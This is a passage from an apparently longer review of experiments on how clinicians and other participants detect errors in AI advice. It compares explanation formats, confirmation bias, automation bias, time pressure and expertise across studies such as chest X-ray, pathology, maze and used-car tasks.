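This experiment varied the form and accuracy of the advice, but not whether it agreed with the pilot's own diagnosis. The 89 percent therefore measures how much harm wrong information does under time pressure, and none of it can be attributed to fit. When the display wrongly reported ice on the tailplane, some pilots may already have suspected ice there, while others may have abandoned a correct diagnosis.

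### Biased diagnoses with and without explanations

The best-known medical experiment with wrong advice tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's bias. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

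Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations were image-based, so they could show which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction but did not describe its reasoning in words. Lead researcher Sarah Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians need explanations of a model's decisions in a form they can understand.

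Explanations that clinicians understood would still help only if they were faithful enough to reveal the model's bias. Jabbour and colleagues did not vary how closely the model's reasons resembled the clinicians' own, so their results do not show whether a closer match would have helped or made matters worse.

A small benefit from explanations is also hard to interpret if a study reports only overall accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 87.7 percent with an AI prediction and 88.5 percent when the prediction came with a map of the image regions that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Even if it had been, the maps might have helped surgeons accept more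 of the AI's correct answers without helping them catch its mistakes.

### Explanations in words and in pictures

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right in 70 percent of cases.

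Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers told them they were working with four different models, although the same image classifier made all the predictions. Participants in the top 20 percent earned double pay as an incentive to stay attentive.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They took time to read the explanations, spending an average of 42.8 seconds on each X-ray with a written explanation, compared with 36.0 seconds when they had none.

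Averaged over right and wrong suggestions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time when its advice came with text alone and 63.8 percent of the time otherwise. This extra agreement helped when the AI was right but explained its reasons poorly. Accuracy in those cases was 6.6 points higher with text than with saliency maps. Written explanations seem to have increased people's willingness to accept advice more than their ability to judge it.

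Participants nevertheless ranked text explanations highest on average and saliency maps last. They also thought the model with saliency maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text. A hospital that chose between these explanations by asking its doctors which they preferred would pick text, which led to more missed errors.

The text explanations may have appealed to clinicians partly because the wording was familiar. The AI had learned to write them from sentences in real radiology reports, so they described findings in clinicians' usual language. It generated each explanation to accompany a diagnosis it had already predicted. This looks like a presentation match with no guarantee of faithfulness. But Kayser and colleagues did not vary how familiar the wording was, and text differs from a coloured map in many other ways. They suggest that the text's assertive or humanlike tone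 may have encouraged people to trust it.

Three radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was. When a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively correct written explanation, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than without one. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Because several diseases can produce the same shadow on an X-ray, a clinician who checks an explanation against the image may find every statement true even though the explanation supports the wrong diagnosis.

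Combining text with a map gave the best results when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, possibly because a map can contradict the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, the clinician has a reason to doubt both.

### Separating advice from reasons

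In *Fool Me Once?*, each participant saw different X-rays with each kind of explanation, and the researchers used statistical models to allow for differences in difficulty. By contrast, clinicians in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* first chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw the same dose with an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced this explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling how much each factor had supposedly contributed.

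Researchers could use this sequence to test reason match. After clinicians chose a dose and wrote down their reasons, the AI's explanation could cite those reasons in half the cases and different ones in the other half, with the AI's dose kept the same. If some of the AI's doses were wrong, the comparison would show whether clinicians found errors harder to detect when the explanation cited their own reasons. The insulin study varied whether the reasons were sound but didn't vary whether they matched the clinician's own.

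There is some evidence that clinicians treat explanations selectively. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, by Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, examined decisions about whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, report that clinicians in that study used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions but kept those decisions even when the explanations contradicted them. If so, an explanation that matches a clinician's reasons may add to her confidence, while one that does not may have little effect.

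### Advice that repeats the clinician's mistake

The most direct test of whether clinicians miss errors in advice that matches their own answer is to give wrong advice to clinicians who have already answered incorrectly. The advice either repeats the clinician's mistake or contains a different one. If matching makes errors harder to detect, clinicians should reject advice that repeats their mistake less often than advice that contains a different one.

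This test is impossible with only two possible answers. If a patient has either pneumonia or heart failure and the clinician picks the wrong one, any advice that contradicts her is right, so wrong advice can contradict only clinicians who started out right. If such a study finds that people reject wrong advice more often when it contradicts them, the reason may just be that those people already knew the answer.

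Diagnosis avoids the problem because it has many possible answers. In a Japanese study from 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 case descriptions, and half of the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI. In eight cases, the list left out the correct diagnosis. If physicians had committed to a diagnosis before seeing such a list, researchers could compare those whose wrong diagnosis appeared on it with those whose wrong diagnosis did not.

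Recording the first judgement is also useful with newer AI tools. The 2025 trial *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* tested how an AI recommender changed physicians' decisions, and whether the patient's race and sex affected those decisions. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a management plan, and then worked with the recommender. The same procedure could measure how well physicians detect errors if some recommendations were deliberately wrong and researchers assigned the wrong ones at random to match or contradict the first plan.

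Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke that comes closer to directly testing whether reliance depends on fit with the user's reasoning. Medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong first judgement, almost none of them changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

Many measures of appropriate reliance would have left out these errors, but the figure does not show that confirmation caused them. People who have just made a decision may rarely change it even without advice. Suppose that 100 clinicians make the same mistake and five of them would correct it on a second look without advice. If the AI confirms the mistake and only two correct it, confirmation has prevented three corrections, even though 98 errors follow matching advice. To measure this effect, an experiment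 needs a group that takes a second look with no advice.

### Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues looked for this effect in a task where answers range from 0 to 100 percent. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they made half their estimates against a ten-second countdown.

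Estimating the proportion of tumour cells in a sample matters because some molecular tests work only if there are enough of them. A pathologist who overestimates the proportion may approve a sample with too few, and the test may then miss a mutation. The AI was a real model that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made large errors on others.

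The researchers did not control whether the AI agreed with a given pathologist. They measured the match afterwards, as the distance between the AI's prediction and the pathologist's estimate from two weeks earlier. A prediction within 15 percentage points counted as close. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly the final answer depended on each number:

final estimate ≈ constant + *a* × first estimate + *b* × AI prediction

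| | Weight of first estimate (*a*) | Weight of AI prediction (*b*) | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close predictions (78 estimates) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Distant predictions (139 estimates) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Close predictions seemed to influence pathologists more, and pathologists felt more confident after seeing them. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI caused confirmation bias by supporting mistaken first judgements. The result fits that explanation, but how they selected cases could have produced at least part of the difference.

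The analysis included only cases in which the pathologist's first and final estimates were both more than five points from the truth. For close predictions, the AI also had to be wrong by more than five points in the same direction as the pathologist. Distant predictions didn't have to meet this condition, so the AI could be right in those cases.

Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 65 percent, and the AI predicts 42 percent. If she changes her estimate to 43, her answer is correct and the analysis excludes the case. If she only moves to 60, the case stays in. Among predictions far from the first estimate, this rule removes cases in which people followed good advice, which makes those predictions look less influential than they were. Among close predictions, it removes cases in which people rejected the AI's error and found the right answer, which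 makes those predictions look more influential than they were.

The same rule restricts the analysis to wrong final answers, so the study cannot show how often pathologists caught the AI's mistakes, or whether they caught fewer of the mistakes that matched their own.

The regression weights are also hard to interpret as influence. The pathologist's estimates and the AI's prediction are based on the same image, so the prediction would help to predict her second estimate even if she never saw it. This would be especially true of close predictions if they came mostly from images on which the AI worked well. A third round of estimates without AI would have shown how much of the weight comes from the image itself. The evidence that pathologists favoured matching errors is therefore suggestive at best.

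### Time pressure and the size of the shift

The experiment gives clearer evidence about time pressure. For each estimate, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far the pathologist moved towards the AI's answer, on a scale from 0 (she kept her first answer) to 1 (she adopted the AI's). If she first said 40 percent, the AI said 60 and she settled on 50, the value is 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Both averages together include all 560 AI-assisted estimates, so this comparison does not have the selection problem.

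The researchers expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias, but they report that it reduced the bias. They measured the bias by how much farther the final answer was from the AI's prediction for each additional point of distance between that prediction and the first estimate. The result was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

A simpler interpretation is that the pathologists gave the AI more weight regardless of match. Someone who always moves 35 percent of the way towards the AI ends up at 65 percent of the original distance from it, which gives a slope of 0.65 without any bias towards matching advice. Always moving 44 percent of the way gives a slope of 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues added the regression with separate weights because they recognised that fixed weights could produce such slopes, but they did not repeat it for time pressure.

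The researchers suggest that when time is short, confirmation bias gives way to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for information yourself. A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), examines this tendency in the same kind of task. The air traffic controllers at Shannon also accepted more advice when traffic was busy.

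Advice that shares people's errors can do more harm even if they have no confirmation bias and give all advice the same weight. For example, a pathologist might estimate that an image has 62 percent tumour cells when the true figure is 50. If the AI predicts 66, any compromise between the two estimates is at least 12 points too high. If it predicts 38, its error is as large as hers but in the opposite direction, so a compromise halfway between them is exactly right. Because averaging cancels opposite errors but not shared ones, an assistant that makes the same mistakes as its user would leave her worse off than an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes.

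### What experts can check and what they expect

Experience did not protect pilots from the poor eastern route in Layton and colleagues' experiment. They averaged 9,300 hours as airline pilots, and the researchers found no apparent relationship between how well they did and how much or what kind of flying they had done. With only ten pilots per version, the study could have missed anything but a strong relationship. All the pilots knew how unpredictable summer storms in Texas are, but those who accepted the eastern route did not apply this knowledge to it, so more knowledge of the same kind might not have helped them.

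In the icing experiment, wrong information harmed pilots' performance less when they were more familiar with the type of icing. This compares pilots with themselves, so it is better evidence than a comparison of senior and junior staff. Someone who recognises the feel of a wing stall has a reason to doubt a display that reports ice on the tail.

Knowledge also gives experts firmer expectations. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists received AI recommendations about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The psychologists trusted and accepted recommendations more when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Those who rated their expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match. This scepticism is useful when the expert is right, but it can lead her to reject a correction. The study measured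 acceptance and used self-reported expertise, so it does not show whether the more confident psychologists were better at telling good recommendations from bad.

Experts also miss planted errors in tasks they do routinely. In another study that Rosbach and colleagues mention, pathology experts checked an AI's labels of dividing cells and failed to reject many false ones that researchers had planted. Kayser and colleagues chose clinicians who were not radiologists, expecting them to know enough to question the AI but not enough to ignore it. Radiologists might have recognized more easily when a plausible written explanation was wrong, or they might have been more impressed by one that sounded like their own reports.

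Experts check AI advice better but hold firmer expectations, so the overall effect of expertise on error detection depends on which of these matters more. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. Working alone, a trainee would make 40 of the same errors, and a specialist would make 20. The trainee catches half of the errors she would not have made herself and a tenth of those she would have, for a total of 34. The specialist catches 90 percent of the errors she would not have made. Because she is surer of herself, she catches only 5 percent of those she would have made, but her total is still higher, at 73.

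The specialist misses far fewer of the AI's errors than the trainee does (27 compared with 66), but she shares a larger proportion of them with the AI (19 of 27, compared with 36 of 66). More training of the same kind might help her catch the other eight. To catch the 19, she would need a measurement that does not depend on her assumption or a colleague who does not share it. A hospital could identify these 19 cases only if it knew what she would have decided without the AI.

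## Laboratory experiments on explanations and error detection

Researchers can show people the same kind of answer with a human explanation, a machine explanation or none, and count how many wrong answers they accept. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used this approach to test whether human explanations work better than machine ones. Participants saw a question, a passage of about 150 words and an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and decided whether the answer was right.

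One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, it was "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". A few words later, the passage also says that he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, so a reader who checks only whether the answer appears in the passage will accept it.

### Human and machine explanations

To collect human explanations, Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to answer four questions each and justify their answers, either by highlighting words in the passage or by writing a reason. They got 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. Sixty of the written ones copied or paraphrased the passage, and only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with a tempting alternative. For example, one person justified £21,000 as the top school fee for day pupils by noting that £27,000 was for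 boarders.

The machine explanations came from three methods. Two calculated how much each word had contributed to the answer from BERT, the question-answering language model, and highlighted the 15 highest-scoring words. People had also highlighted about 15 words on average, but mostly different ones, and the machine's choices were more scattered. For the third method, the researchers told ChatGPT to explain why BERT's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT had no access to BERT's calculations, so its explanations could be plausible without reflecting how BERT had reached its answer.

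Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four of them wrong. Each person saw one type of explanation or none, and the researchers told everyone that both answers and explanations came from an AI. The highlights and the written explanations accompanied different sets of questions, so results can be compared only within a set.

| Questions | What participants saw | Judgements that were correct |
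|---|---|---|
| First set | no explanation | 79.2% |
| First set | only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| First set | human highlights | 71.9% |
| First set | machine highlights (relevance propagation) | 72.5% |
| First set | machine highlights (integrated gradients) | 80.8% |
| Second set | no explanation | 72.5% |
| Second set | supporting sentence from the passage | 67.5% |
| Second set | ChatGPT's explanation | 67.5% |
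| Second set | human written explanation | 76.7% |

None of the differences in either set was statistically significant. Participants found human highlights more helpful than both kinds of machine highlights. The gap was largest with integrated gradients, at 1.2 points on a five-point scale, yet participants who saw those highlights judged the most answers correctly. In the second set, participants trusted the supporting sentence more than ChatGPT's explanation, but each group made 81 correct judgements out of 120.

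These totals combine right and wrong answers. Across all conditions, people accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (94.7 percent) but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52.0 percent). Since they rarely rejected a right answer, large differences between the groups probably came from how they handled wrong answers. If the 29 mistaken rejections were spread evenly over the nine conditions, people with human highlights missed about half of the errors, and people with integrated gradients missed about a third.

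That is only an estimate, and with 15 or 16 people per condition the gap could easily be due to chance. The wrong answers also differed, because human explanations accompanied people's answers and machine explanations accompanied BERT's. Readers may find a person's misreading of a passage more convincing than a language model's, whatever words are highlighted. In the second set, however, people did at least as well with human explanations of human mistakes as with the other explanations, so there is no sign that human mistakes were generally harder to spot.

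The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations closer to human ones help people find errors, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. It also tested a loose form of reason match, because the highlights resembled what people in general would mark, and the researchers did not measure whether they matched each reader's own reasons.

### What makes an explanation seem good

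Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge highlights by comparing them with the words they would have picked, a tendency they call "explanation confirmation bias". Before the experiment began, they noticed that they themselves thought an explanation was good when the machine highlighted the words they expected, and felt frustrated when it didn't. This is similar to Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory that people compare an AI's explanation with their own.

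Participants' ratings partly fit this suspicion. They rated human highlights as better than those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right. If convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, they are evidence that an answer is right, so human highlights should have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants rated each explanation after judging the answer. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong would be unlikely to praise the highlights supporting it, so the ratings may be more a result of participants' judgments than a sign of what influenced them.

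People also rated the human highlights no higher than a control condition in which only the answer was highlighted. Both directed people to the relevant part of the passage, while the machine highlights were scattered across it. Going straight to the relevant part saves time when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, as with "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", the reader sees a highlighted phrase that appears to support it and may not look at the sentence that contains the real title.

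Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's *utility*, or whether it helps users achieve their goal, from its plausibility and faithfulness. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, users' helpfulness ratings were a misleading measure of utility for finding errors, because explanations with higher ratings were less useful for that goal.

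### Why people with less trust did better

People who trusted the AI less made more correct judgements, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance. Satisfaction with the explanations and their perceived helpfulness also correlated negatively with performance, at −0.25 and −0.26. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after they had judged all eight answers, so detecting errors may have lowered their trust. Someone who had caught four errors in eight answers had more reason to distrust the AI than someone who had noticed none. The experiment therefore cannot establish that good explanations create trust and that trust makes people careless.

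The direction of the correlation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A trusting reader might accept 98 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, while a wary reader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in this experiment, the trusting reader judges 64 percent of them correctly and the wary reader 80 percent. If only a tenth are wrong, the trusting reader does better, with 91.2 percent against 88, even though neither has changed how they read and the wary reader still catches more than twice as many errors. The two would be equally accurate with an AI that is right about 83 percent of the time.

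Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's 50 percent accuracy may have produced the correlation. To show that trust itself makes people miss errors, researchers would have to change trust without changing anything else, for instance by describing the same AI more favourably to half the participants.

### The cost of checking

An explanation might fail to expose errors because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. On this account, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than working out the answer unaided.

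In the experiment, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, a coloured line showed the AI's route from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, this line went through a wall. Because there were four exits, participants who ignored the AI would seldom pick the same wrong exit by chance.

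The first study, with 340 participants, used three sizes of maze. In small and medium mazes, over-reliance did not differ notably between people who saw the route and people who saw only the suggested exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and had higher final accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but it is easy to check whether a marked route crosses a wall.

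The second study comes closest to isolating presentation match. Researchers gave a new group of 170 people the route as a list of steps ("left, left, up, right, down") and compared them with those who had seen the line. Both explanations described the same kind of route, but the line was drawn where people would trace it themselves, while people had to translate the list onto the maze. People missed more errors with the list than with the line in medium and large mazes. The list appeared to be no better than having no explanation.

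Here a closer match improved error detection because drawing the route on the maze made a faulty route easier to recognise without making it more persuasive.

In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the faults even more obvious by turning the line blue wherever it continued beyond a wall. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. If each saw three wrong suggestions, as the design implies, that is 0 out of 45, so the true rate could still be several percent. But the result suggests that people do not follow an AI out of habit when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

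In a fourth study, 114 people received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The larger bonus made checking more worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always leads to the right exit, a check is worth roughly 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. At the studies' basic pay of 4 dollars for 20 minutes, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work and 0.2 cents for just over half a second.

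The argument also applies to tasks with higher stakes, but checking was unusually effective in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visibly faulty route, and finding the fault proved the answer wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues found with clinicians that a chest X-ray explanation can contain only true statements and still support the wrong diagnosis. Making such an explanation easier to read does not help readers notice the error.

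### When people have no answer of their own

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a seemingly opposite result. In its experiment, explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw which words had counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty is

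d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.1, where 92 percent of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47 percent did.

People agreed with the AI's mistakes more often as the decisions became harder. On easy decisions, people who saw highlighted words as explanations agreed with fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the group with explanations agreed with the AI slightly more than the group without them.

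The results of the two experiments are compatible because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but it has one solution, and people can check whether a route crosses a wall. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it could plausibly describe either a professor or a psychologist. Highlighting "research" and "patients" shows what influenced the AI without settling which profession is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against. Explanations therefore helped in the large mazes, where they gave people a way to check the answer, and in the easy biographies, where people already had an answer in mind.

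The evidence from the biographies is weaker than that from the mazes. The effect of explanations on agreement with the AI changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also compared people's answers with answers given without AI. Wrong advice made people more likely to agree with the AI's mistakes at every level of difficulty, and this increase did not differ significantly between people who saw explanations and people who did not.

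How the researchers chose the biographies matters even more for research on fit. They wanted to be sure that anyone who agreed with the AI had been influenced by it and had not just made the same mistake. They therefore asked 12 volunteers to label 30 biographies that the AI had misclassified, and dropped the 11 for which the volunteers' most common answer was the AI's wrong one. Those 11 were the ones on which an explanation would most likely have sounded right to a mistaken reader. The proportion dropped may not be typical, because the researchers had picked the 30 by hand.

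Intuition probably matters in both kinds of case, since people sense whether an answer looks right before they study the reasons. Valerie Chen and colleagues had used the same biography task in a 2023 study of intuition and reliance. Zhang and colleagues list that study among those in which explanations did help people rely on AI appropriately. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *Imperfections of XAI* that the benefit came from showing people similar examples, which improved their decisions so much that they and the AI did better together than either did alone. This may be because people can compare a case with an example and draw their own conclusion, whereas a highlighted word only points to something the AI used.

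If so, designers should look for explanations that give people new grounds for judging the case. For difficult decisions, Zhang and colleagues similarly favour information that fits how users in a field already decide, such as references to the medical literature or the diagrams doctors use to represent heart murmurs, over accounts of a model's inner workings. They did not test such explanations, which could still persuade people for the wrong reasons. But a doctor who at first agrees with the AI can read a cited article and may find that it contradicts the AI.

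### Explanations that do not fit the answer

So far, the explanations have all supported the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues used photographs of birds to examine what happens when they do not. Of their 136 participants, 83 had considerable expertise in identifying birds and 53 had less. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and its explanation. The explanation was either a description of the bird or three similar photographs.

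Half of the suggestions were wrong, and so were half of the explanations in each group. One wrong explanation showed photographs of three other species alongside the correct answer, "Nashville Warbler". People who had first chosen the wrong species switched to the AI's correct answer more often when its explanation was also correct. Poor explanations can therefore make people reject good advice, as Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues also found with logic puzzles.

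Spitzer and colleagues found that this effect depended on expertise, but they report its direction inconsistently. Their regression indicates that correct explanations helped less experienced participants more, but they describe the plotted results as showing that these participants switched more often after incorrect explanations. The effect of format is clearer. Experts were more likely to accept correct advice when they saw photographs, and less experienced participants were more likely to accept it when they read a description. To use a photograph of a similar warbler, a person has to know which differences matter.

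The study also tested the popular idea that explanations should suit whether a person thinks in words or in pictures. People with a more visual style were more likely to switch to correct advice, but style did not change which format worked better for this. When people had to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice, the format mattered more for those with a verbal style. Matching explanations to thinking style may therefore affect how well people resist wrong advice without affecting how readily they accept correct advice, so a study of acceptance alone would miss the effect.

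These researchers call an explanation "correct" if it fits the AI's suggestion, even if the suggestion is wrong. If the AI mistakes one warbler for another, three photographs of the species it wrongly suggested count as a correct explanation and make the suggestion look coherent. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but the three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. A careful observer could have used this technically incorrect explanation to find the right answer, an opportunity that is lost when explanations always fit the AI's suggestion.

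In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues varied whether answers came with explanations and sources and whether the explanations contradicted themselves. Explanations generally made people follow more advice, good or bad, but inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as an exception to the usual pattern. A contradiction helps because the reader can notice it without knowing the subject. But it helps only if errors tend to produce contradictions, and a system that makes its explanations consistent may remove the contradiction without correcting the error.

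Sources give users a way to check an answer beyond reading its explanation. The explanation and the answer may come from the same system and share a mistake, but a source usually exists independently of both. How much a source helps depends on whether the user opens it and how long it takes to find the relevant passage.

### When the parts of an AI agree

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people could use disagreement among an AI's own assessments. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, to judge whether the prices in online advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had established the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. The last assessment was its overall advice.

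The experiment had four groups of 60 people, and each participant saw 16 cars. The first group saw only the overall advice. The second also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. The overall advice was right for 12 of the 16 cars.

| | Overall advice only | With separate verdicts | With an explanation | With both |
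|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

These figures suggest that every addition helped. But from the first condition to the fourth, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, while the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. With only two possible verdicts, anyone who rejects wrong advice is right, so final accuracy follows directly from these rates:

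- overall advice only: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- separate verdicts and explanations: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

For every 1,000 cars, participants in the fourth condition, which had the fullest display, followed 72 more pieces of correct advice than those in the first but also accepted 21 more pieces of wrong advice, a net gain of 51 correct decisions. They gained overall because three quarters of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted all of it without reading it would therefore have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than the average participant in any condition. If accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the fullest display would have been the worst choice.

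The two pairs of rates give a d' of 0.31 in the first condition and 0.38 in the fourth, so discrimination was very low in both and hardly changed. The main difference was that people in the fourth condition were more inclined to say yes.

The fall in error detection is less certain than the rise in acceptance. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, and the difference in rejecting it across the four conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.218). The evidence for a fall was stronger when Mishra and colleagues pooled the conditions into two larger groups, with and without separate verdicts. People who saw the verdicts rejected 35.8 percent of wrong advice, and the others rejected 41.9 percent (p = 0.040). Explanations alone did not clearly reduce error detection. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, while rejection of wrong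 advice fell only from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference well within chance.

The researchers expected the separate verdicts to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict might prompt people to look again. Instead, they affected people only when they agreed:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
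| Verdicts conflict, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts conflict, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict made people accept more advice of both kinds. But agreement was no evidence that the advice was right in this experiment, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

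Participants had no way of knowing this because they received no feedback. Outside the laboratory, two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right. But here both assessments came from the same model, which could misjudge the value of a certain make of car both times. Participants may have treated the assessments as more independent than they were.

This resembles the problem of a user and an assistant who make the same errors, but Mishra and colleagues did not vary how well the advice fitted participants' own judgement. They also did not ask participants for their own judgement before showing them the advice, so some who "followed" it may have reached the same verdict without it.

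Participants may have failed to use the conflict because nobody explained what it meant. Each written explanation supported only its own verdict, so a participant could read good cases for both "reasonable", based on the photographs, and "overpriced", based on the specifications, without any help choosing between them. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people how reliable the advice tends to be when the verdicts conflict, or explaining why they conflict. They also consider showing the separate verdicts only when there is a conflict, so that agreement doesn't falsely reassure users. However, users might soon learn that the absence of separate verdicts means agreement, and be reassured anyway.

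### Short tasks with frequent errors

Although these experiments differ in what they tested, they share several conditions that people seldom meet at work:

| Experiment | Decisions with AI per person | Share of advice that was wrong | First answer recorded for the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pafla and colleagues | 8 | 50% | no |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues (study 1) | 30, or 15 in large mazes | 20% | no |
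| Zhang and colleagues | 19 | 26% | no |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 12 | 50% | yes |
| Mishra and colleagues | 16 | 25% | no |

Errors have to be frequent in such experiments, or there would be too few to count. But their frequency probably changes how people behave. In the earlier calculation for the mazes, a check was worth 10 cents when one suggestion in five was wrong. If only one in 50 were wrong, a check would be worth 1 cent, or three seconds of work at the same pay. People who weigh the value of a check against the time it takes would check a reliable assistant much less, so they might catch a smaller share of its rare errors than the laboratory results suggest.

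Final accuracy is an even poorer guide to how well users detect errors when those errors are rare. If an AI were right 98 percent of the time, a fall in error detection from 43.8 to 35.4 percent would reduce final accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, which a company that tracked only final decisions would be unlikely to notice.

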